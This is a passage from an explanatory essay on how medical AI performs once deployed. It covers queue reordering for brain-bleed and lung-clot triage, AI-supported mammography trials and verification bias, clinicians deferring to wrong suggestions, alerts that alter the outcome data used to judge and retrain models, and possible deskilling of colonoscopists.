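unflagged scans: Sρ ÷ [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

With ten minutes per scan and 15% of scans flagged, the formulas give these waits:

| Share of the radiologist's time taken up | Without software | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 9 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 11 minutes | 222 minutes |

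The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but a flag saves about five minutes in the quiet department and three hours in the overloaded one. A bleed the software misses joins the unflagged scans and waits longer than it would have without the software. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, simulated a reading queue and likewise found that the time saved depended on workload and staffing as well as the classifier's AUROC.

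False alarms lengthen the queue of flagged scans and delay everyone else. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a moderately busy clinic with software for blocked brain arteries but none for subdural bleeding, which collects between the brain and the skull. Patients with blocked arteries benefited most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with subdural bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer. At higher false alarm rates, the benefit shrank and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

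### Flags that change the reading order

The commentary *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* discusses a 2021 study in which O'Neill and colleagues tested whether it matters how a flag reaches the radiologist. A busy academic practice introduced commercial software that detects brain bleeds in three phases between September 2017 and March 2019. The flag first appeared as a pop-up on a side monitor, then as a mark beside the scan in the worklist (the list from which radiologists pick their next scan), and finally as a mark that also moved the scan up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the mark alone affected waiting times. When the software also moved flagged scans up the list, they waited about 12 minutes and unflagged scans waited about 15.

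A later prospective study, by Savage and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, found no gain. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the study covered 9,954 head scans from 2021, before and after the hospital began using software from Aidoc, an Israeli company. Reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it. The flags appeared in a floating window outside the worklist, and the researchers suggested this may have slowed the reports. The first two phases of O'Neill's study are consistent with that explanation.

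Aidoc objected that radiologists often call about a bleed immediately and finish the report later. This is a fair criticism of turnaround time as a measure, since a late report doesn't necessarily mean late treatment. But it doesn't show that the software led radiologists to open the scans sooner.

A hospital can also get the benefit without automatic reordering if its radiologists choose to use the scores. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) describes a Korean hospital that displayed a probability of bleeding beside each scan in the worklist and let two radiologists decide what to read first. Before the change, they read scans largely in order of arrival. Afterwards, reading order had almost no relation to arrival order, and the median position of a scan with bleeding moved from about seventh in the day to first or second.

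Queue length matters as much as the display. Ginat measured how long scans at the University of Chicago waited before one of five radiologists opened them. The radiologists used Aidoc's software with both a pop-up and a reordered worklist.

| Where the patient was | Average wait, not flagged | Average wait, flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 85 minutes | 72 minutes | 201 |
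| Hospital ward | 390 minutes | 352 minutes | 1,457 |
| Outpatient clinic | 674 minutes | 70 minutes | 39 |

The difference in the emergency department was not statistically significant, probably because radiologists there already open scans quickly. Outpatients gained ten hours because the department normally leaves their scans until last. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania that also concentrated on scans doctors had ordered as routine. When the software detected bleeding, the researchers changed the scan's priority to urgent. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans made urgent and 512 minutes for those left as routine.

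These savings are large but apply to few patients. Only 39 of Ginat's 1,829 flagged scans came from outpatients. Where most emergencies arrive, a doctor has already done much of the software's job by marking the scan as urgent.

Software that flags clots in the lungs gives a cleaner test, because the same department can have a long queue by day and a short one at night. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,252 chest scans at the University of Chicago from before and after the hospital introduced another Aidoc product. In working hours, the average wait for a report on a scan with a clot fell by 22 minutes, from 69 to 47. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by about three minutes, which could be due to chance. A queueing model built from the hospital's workload had predicted reductions of 30 minutes in working hours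 and two minutes at other times.

That agreement is good evidence for the queueing explanation, though the study depended on people in a way its title doesn't suggest. Staff typed in when each scan ended, while the computer recorded when the report was finished. The researchers had to discard 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the report appeared to have been finished before the scan ended.

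Reordering a queue cannot shorten the average wait, because the time saved for one patient is added to the waits of others. If all patients get faster reports, something else must have changed. In the Korean hospital, the time to a final report fell by about two-fifths for scans with bleeding and by slightly more for scans without it, so the change in reading order is better evidence of the software's effect than the time saved. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a network of radiologists who read emergency scans remotely. Reports on all scans came 27 minutes sooner in June 2021, with the software, than in June 2020. Radiologists also began assessing scans with bleeding 31 minutes sooner, but only about 70 patients had bleeds and the difference was not statistically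 significant. Radiologists may have worked faster because the software reassured them about normal scans, or the network may have had more staff or shorter queues in the second year.

Radiologists can also filter the flags. In a summary of a study at three hospitals, Aidoc's *AI-Driven Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on ED Head CT* reports that radiologists opened scans with a newly found bleed after 12.9 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 minutes for unflagged scans and 16.2 minutes for falsely flagged ones. The software displayed a few key images with each flag, so radiologists could apparently dismiss many of the false ones at a glance. This protects the other patients in the queue, but the reading order then reflects a radiologist's judgement as well as the software's.

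### The first software for mammograms

Software has a longer history in breast screening, and it began badly. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then turn on the marks and look again. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, based on tests with stored mammograms, and the federal Medicare program soon paid extra for its use. By 2012, American clinics used CAD for more than four in five screening mammograms.

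In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more healthy women in every thousand were called back for further tests. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The rate of cancer detection hardly changed, from 4.15 per thousand mammograms before CAD to 4.20 after.

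Those clinics were new to the technology and mostly used film. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower when they used it.

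The tests with stored mammograms had correctly measured what the programs could detect. But an early program put one or two false marks on a typical examination. With four or five cancers in every thousand women, a radiologist had to dismiss hundreds of marks for each one that lay on a cancer, and she would have found most of those cancers anyway. Radiologists learned to ignore the marks, much as Duke's staff did with the sepsis pop-ups, and some may also have begun to trust that an unmarked mammogram showed no cancer.

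CAD did not change the rest of the reading process. A single radiologist still read each mammogram, with no guidance on which ones needed more time.

### One reader or two

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading finds more cancers than a single reading but takes twice the work, and breast radiologists are scarce.

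The Swedish MASAI trial used software called Transpara to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without the software between April 2021 and December 2022. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and, as CAD had done, marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software, reports that one radiologist read the trial's examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

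*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the software group and 5.0 in the comparison group. Radiologists did 44% less reading with the software, almost entirely because of the sorting rule. If a tenth of examinations score 10, a thousand women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer.

The PRAIM study in Germany tested a different arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using the software. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled more than half of the examinations as normal, and the radiologists saw that label before they began reading. The software also had a "safety net", which showed a warning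 and marked the suspicious area when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then keep or change her judgement.

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads a low-risk mammogram | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| Who reads a high-risk mammogram | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| When the software's findings appear | During the reading | Normal label before it, warning after it |
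| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without software | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled, with and without software | 2.1% and 1.9% | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| Number of readings | 44% fewer | Unchanged |

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and could already see whether it had labelled the examination normal. The researchers adjusted for who the readers were and for the software's rating. This addresses the most obvious bias but may not account for everything a radiologist might have noticed.

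The safety net probably accounted for much of the gain. Its warning appeared in about 4,000 examinations, and radiologists who accepted it found 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per thousand women in the software group. The total difference between the groups was about 1.0 per thousand. The second radiologist might have found some of the 204 anyway.

### Cancers that nobody biopsied

Both studies count the cancers that screening found, but measuring accuracy also requires counting the ones screening missed. A pathologist has to examine tissue to confirm a breast cancer, and a woman usually has a biopsy only if a radiologist recalls her. The label therefore depends on the recall decision. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

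Scoring software against radiologists' labels can make it look worse than the radiologists who supplied them. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have a cancer that shows on the mammogram. Radiologists recall 60 of them. Of the 20 they miss, ten develop a lump before their next screening, and ten have a slow cancer that causes no symptoms in that time. Software run on the same mammograms flags 55 of the 60, five of the ten with lumps and seven of the ten with slow cancers.

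| Which cancers the researchers count | Radiologists' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Only those confirmed after a recall | 60 of 60 (100%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Also those that appeared before the next screening | 60 of 70 (86%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| All 80 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |

If the labels came only from radiologists' recalls, the radiologists would never be recorded as missing a cancer, and the 12 women whose cancers only the software noticed would be counted as false alarms.

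Cancers diagnosed between two screenings are called *interval cancers*. They tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, and screening programmes use their rate as a measure of quality. Counting them corrects part of the bias, because a woman with a lump gets a biopsy whatever the radiologists decided. But slow cancers stay hidden until a later screening, and some fast ones were not visible at the last screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran Transpara on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer. In about a fifth of cases, the software gave the top score and marked the cancer correctly, and two radiologists could see some sign of it in hindsight.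 One of the researchers worked for the software's maker. The radiologists also knew that every woman had later had cancer, which makes a faint sign easier to accept.

The MASAI trial mainly aimed to compare interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts after two years.

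| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate would not be meaningfully worse with the software, and it did. This is reassuring because most women in the software group no longer had a second reader. It doesn't show that the software prevents interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The software group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), but these numbers are small too.

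Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but only 11 fewer were found in that group afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so unless the difference is due to chance, the comparison group probably had about 65 more cancers that nobody found. Some of the extra cancers in the software group would have been found at the next screening anyway, so the software gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a cancer that would never have caused harm can look like that too. Results from the next rounds of screening would help distinguish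 earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis, since earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find later.

Even a randomised trial can calculate sensitivity only from the cancers that somebody eventually biopsied, so the hidden cancers also affect the sensitivity figures. The 74% for two radiologists is 262 of the 355 cancers that became known. If the comparison group had about 420 cancers, as the software group did, its sensitivity was nearer 62%.

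Some programmes let the software refer examinations for further review. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. An examination with a high enough score from the software went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged it normal, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists at the meeting still decided whom to recall, so a cancer that only the software had flagged could be biopsied if they accepted the warning.

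### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists who see the software's assessment may adopt its mistakes. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which was presented as an AI program's output but chosen by the researchers. After a run of correct suggestions, the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

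| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists categorized fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the program suggested a wrong category. A wrong category is not always a missed cancer, and a clinic would soon stop using a program that is wrong 30% of the time. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment is still strong evidence that expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions, at least within a single session. It did not test whether radiologists lose skill after years of using such software.

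Prinster and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024 for chest X-rays. They gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, advice from a simulated AI system, with one of two forms of explanation. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 93% if the explanation pointed to the relevant part of the image and 85% if it took the other form. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was only about a quarter with either form.

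Radiologists who read brain scans in ordinary practice seem better at resisting the software's errors. The Korean software made six mistakes after its introduction, and the radiologists got all six scans right. In Alabama, however, false diagnoses of bleeding rose with the software from about two per thousand normal scans to seven (specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%). The most likely reason for the contrast with the mammogram experiment is that bleeding is usually obvious to a radiologist, whereas radiologists often disagree about how suspicious a shadow in the breast is. A radiologist who is uncertain has more reason to defer to the software.

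It also matters when the radiologist sees the software's output. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had given her opinion, so if the software missed a cancer, the lack of an alert couldn't make her less suspicious while she was forming that opinion. But PRAIM's normal label appeared beforehand, so a wrong label could have made her less suspicious. A second reader who saw the same label would have offered little protection against this.

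In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read each mammogram with a low score, knowing that the software had rated cancer unlikely. In the Norwegian study, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and to 55% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would read each of these mammograms. MASAI's interval cancer rate suggests that this approach harmed few women, perhaps because second readers had seldom caught such cancers before.

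### Better models or better reading

Modern software is much more accurate than the CAD programs of the 1990s, and it also enters the reading process at different points. Because both changed, the contrast between CAD's failure and MASAI's success can't show which change mattered more.

The rule that sends most women's mammograms to only one reader reduces radiologists' work. No improvement in the model would have reduced the number of readings in a programme that still required two radiologists for everyone, as PRAIM did. But the rule's safety depends on how well the model ranks the mammograms. If a hospital had sorted them at random, second readers would never have seen nine in ten of the cancers that needed a second reading.

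The extra cancers are harder to attribute. PRAIM found more cancers while keeping both readers, so the gain does not depend on dropping the second reader. But the software seems to help only if radiologists take it seriously. CAD interrupted them on nearly every examination, while PRAIM's safety net did so on about 1.5%. The rate was lower because the model was more accurate and because the safety net warned a radiologist only when she disagreed with the model's rating of an examination as highly suspicious.

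Sorting could also raise detection by changing what radiologists expect. Suppose that five women in every thousand have a cancer that screening can find and that, as in the Norwegian study, 87% of these cancers are among the 100 examinations with the top score. Then about one in 23 of those examinations shows cancer, compared with one in 200 overall. A radiologist who knows this may look longer and recall more readily. MASAI's readers had both the scores and the marks, so the trial can't separate this effect from the help the marks gave them. Researchers could separate the two by giving some readers only the score and others only the marks.

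The Norwegian study also compared two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%, so the newer version improved only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. Many interval cancers may be invisible on the earlier mammogram. Another possible explanation is verification bias, because a model trained mainly on cancers confirmed after a recall learns to detect what radiologists tend to notice. The Norwegian researchers point out that several competing products reach almost the same AUROC, about 0.93, on Norwegian data. They suggest that accuracy may be near its ceiling, and that the remaining problem may be how to combine the software with the radiologists.

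## When a model changes the data used to judge it

In breast screening, the labels depend on which women radiologists recall. A hospital alert can change the labels more directly, because staff who respond to it may prevent the event it predicted. This creates a feedback loop when people later use those labels to judge or retrain the model.

Some medical models are less exposed to this than others. A hip is either broken or intact at the time of the X-ray, and later treatment can't change which it was. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates diagnostic models, which describe a patient's present state, from prognostic models, which predict a later event such as sepsis, kidney injury or death.

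### How a successful alert loses accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without extra care | In the records, after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
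| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (80 of 100) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Specificity | 87% (780 of 900) | 83% (780 of 940) |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The model is the same in both columns and 40 people are better off, yet every measure of accuracy has fallen. If treatment prevents a share *e* of the events among flagged patients, and *s* is the original sensitivity, then

PPV in the records = original PPV × (1 − e)

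sensitivity in the records = s(1 − e) ÷ (1 − s × e)

If every alert led to a treatment that always worked, *e* would be 1 and both figures would be zero.

An analyst who has only the records can't tell this success from a failure. Another hospital could have healthier patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate. If its model flagged 40 of them along with 160 other people, and its treatment did nothing, the two hospitals' records would be identical. A drop in deteriorations after the alerts began would be some evidence that treatment helped, but a change in the mix of patients could also cause that drop.

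In a systematic review, *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, two-thirds of the studies carried out after hospitals introduced a model did not report its accuracy in use. Of the three that did, one found that accuracy improved and two found that it declined markedly. Those declines are hard to interpret because they could mean that the models were failing or that staff were preventing sepsis.

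Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest that this possibility helps explain poor results such as those from the 2021 Michigan test of ESM v1. It probably explains little of the Michigan result, because a later study at the same hospital by Kamran's team found that the model had flagged only 20% of septic patients before staff ordered a test or treatment, so its alerts had few chances to prevent anything.

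### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A harmful model can also look more accurate after a hospital starts using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

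The following invented figures show what happens to the AUROC if there are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. A committee monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the project was going well.

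For a warning system that adds a helpful treatment nobody received before, the direction reverses, and a falling AUROC indicates benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which direction means harm in each situation. Their proofs assume that the model sorts patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The second assumption doesn't hold in sepsis care, since doctors were treating many septic patients long before any software flagged them. The researchers offer their rules for finding past harm and don't recommend them for approving new models.

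They also prove a result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the event. If a model is well calibrated on past records and stays well calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, then it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose risk doesn't depend on treatment. In the ward example, the flagged patients' risk fell from 40% to 20% after the alerts began, so the model lost its calibration even though it was useful. A hospital that switched off every model that lost calibration would tend to keep the models that had no effect on patients' outcomes.

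### What retraining does

Hospitals have good reasons to retrain their models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews evidence that models lose accuracy as patients, equipment and treatments change. In one study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, models that predicted death in hospital stayed effective for over a year and then gradually declined. Change can also be sudden, as in the first wave of Covid-19, when one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had shifted, according to *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023).

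The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, but those records include the effects of its own alerts. In the ward example, the 200 flagged patients had a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra care, but only 20% deteriorated in the records because they received it. A model retrained on these records would estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital raises an alert only above 30%, it would stop flagging them. Without the extra care, 80 of the next 200 such patients would deteriorate instead of 40. Retraining on that later period alone would return the estimate to 40% and restore the alerts, and the cycle could start again.

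A self-fulfilling prediction has the reverse effect, making a model's error look correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient whom a model wrongly predicts will die. A doctor who trusts the model provides palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, and the next model trained on it predicts an even higher risk of death for similar patients.

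Adam's team simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. The models started with a false alarm rate of 20%. Whenever a model flagged a patient who had survived and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death. They then updated the models on the altered outcomes and tested them on unaltered ones.

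With complete trust in the model, the false alarm rate kept rising as the updates went on. One model's AUROC barely moved over 50 updates because it still ranked patients in nearly the same order, even though more and more survivors scored above its alert threshold. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to keep the false alarm rate at 20%, but they used records in which many false alarms now counted as deaths. In another comparison, a model never updated after its first training did better than one updated on altered records.

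Doctors who accepted only some of the predictions slowed the damage considerably. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and it makes the extreme assumption that every false alarm a doctor believes kills the patient. That can happen when doctors withdraw treatment from people they expect to die, but a sepsis alert normally leads to more care, so the assumption doesn't fit it.

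### Simulations with 130,000 admissions

Vaid and colleagues simulated the more common situation, in which alerts help. They used records of about 130,000 critical care admissions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and a Boston hospital. Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the Michigan tests of ESM v1, helped lead the research.

No patient's care changed in the study. The researchers varied the share of correct alerts that they assumed would prevent the predicted event, from 5% to 75%, and changed that share of the recorded outcomes. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk would now die because staff paid them less attention. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to catch 90% of the deaths. The final results appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and I.M. Matters gives the ranges.

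| What the researchers simulated | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, after hospitals have used it | 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| Building a new model that predicts death, after hospitals have used one for kidney injury | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

These are relative losses. In the 2022 version of the study, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, a loss of 39%. The retrained model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors, up from 560. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

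That loss is surprisingly large, given that only 5% of the correct alerts prevented a death. The assumption about neglect may explain much of it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would die. A model with 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity flags 45 of them and correctly leaves 418 survivors unflagged. If 5% of the correct alerts work, the records contain about two fewer deaths. If 1% of the 418 unflagged survivors instead die of neglect, the records contain about four more. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower the alert threshold enough to flag some of those four, which also flags many healthy patients. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harmed the model even with little or no neglect, but the size of the loss probably depends heavily on this assumption.

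The second scenario shows how one model can damage another that is built later. Kidney injury often precedes death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The training records for the new model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the kidney model's correct alerts worked, 185 of those patients were recorded as survivors instead, although they still looked dangerously ill on arrival. A research team could therefore end up with data altered by a model it had never used.

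In the third scenario, the two models score a patient at the same time, and a doctor acts on one of the scores. The researchers assumed that the doctor's action changes the patient's condition enough to make the other score invalid. When doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, fewer than 1% of the 23,053 predictions from each model became invalid, compared with more than a quarter when doctors acted on 75%. This problem is easier to fix than the other two because a hospital can recalculate every score after treatment changes. Epic's sepsis models already produce new scores every 15 minutes at many hospitals. Recalculation is harder for a clinic that sees a patient twice a year.

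Girish Nadkarni, who helped lead the study, told the University of Michigan in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that predictive models need regular maintenance, like any other medical tool. He did not conclude that hospitals should distrust them. How much maintenance they need depends on how often alerts prevent the events they predict, a rate the researchers had to assume in their simulations.

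### An early-warning model in Toronto

In 2025, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure that rate in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, the software runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the phones of the doctors' team and the charge nurse.

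The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians at the time and later reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment. The researchers then estimated how often an alert had prevented a deterioration, and simulated repeated retraining with a range of prevention rates based on that estimate. The simulation closest to what they observed used a rate of 10%.

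Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, although the changes added up over time. In the 2022 simulation by Vaid's team, one retraining lowered the AUROC by almost 10%, even though the simulated alerts prevented events only about half as often as CHARTwatch's seem to have. The two studies used different patients and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hospital could retrain a moderately effective model once or twice without ruining it.

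The Toronto study is the best evidence so far from a working system, but only its first half used observations of real care. The 10% figure is also a judgement, and because it is based on only 100 alerts at one hospital, the true rate could be quite different.

### Doctors who get used to the software

A model can also change the people it is compared with. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

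In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

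| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained significantly lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the marks become less attentive when the marks are missing, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had such software.

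The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that this heavier workload could itself have lowered the detection rate (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Zhou also suspects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustment.

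The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. Among the 14 male doctors, the detection rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Among the five women, it went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and they account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

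The results with the software on are another reason for doubt. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, they should have done at least as well with the software as they had before it arrived. They found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it, down from 28.4% before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Something that affected all examinations in early 2022, such as the workload or the new patients, would explain both falls. Doctors might also have become less careful with the software on, so loss of skill remains possible.

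Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using the software makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without it will exaggerate the benefit. In their study, the software seems to raise detection by about three points on the later dates, but it brings no improvement compared with the earlier period. Zhou replies that nobody can apply this argument to past trials without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used such software.

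*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, argues that some loss of unaided skill is acceptable if doctors turn their attention to other parts of the job, but becomes unsafe when the software fails and nobody can manage without it. The letter recommends regular practice with the software off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials.

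### Remedies and their costs

A hospital that wants to know whether its model still works needs, at a minimum, a record of whom the model flagged, who saw the alert and what they did about it. Vaid and colleagues recommend this above all, because most other remedies depend on it. Keeping the record mainly takes staff time. An electronic record can log an alert automatically, but not whether the doctor would have ordered the same antibiotic anyway, so the Toronto team had to ask the doctors.

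Vaid's team also gave the retrained model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction. The model relied too heavily on that input, and its accuracy on later patients fell.

*Withholding alerts for a random group of patients* gives the clearest answer. Suppose the hospital in the ward example hides the alerts for a random tenth of its flagged patients. About eight of those 20 people would deteriorate, matching the true PPV of 40%. But with only 20 patients, the hospital could only place the PPV somewhere between about 20% and 60%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 370 alerts, and about 74 of those patients would have a deterioration that treatment could have prevented.

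Withholding alerts is hard to justify if a hospital knows they work, but easier if it doesn't know, since they may be wasting nurses' time or causing unnecessary treatment. Introducing the alerts to wards in stages, as in the Saudi trial SCREEN, lets a hospital compare wards with and without them while ensuring that every ward eventually gets them.

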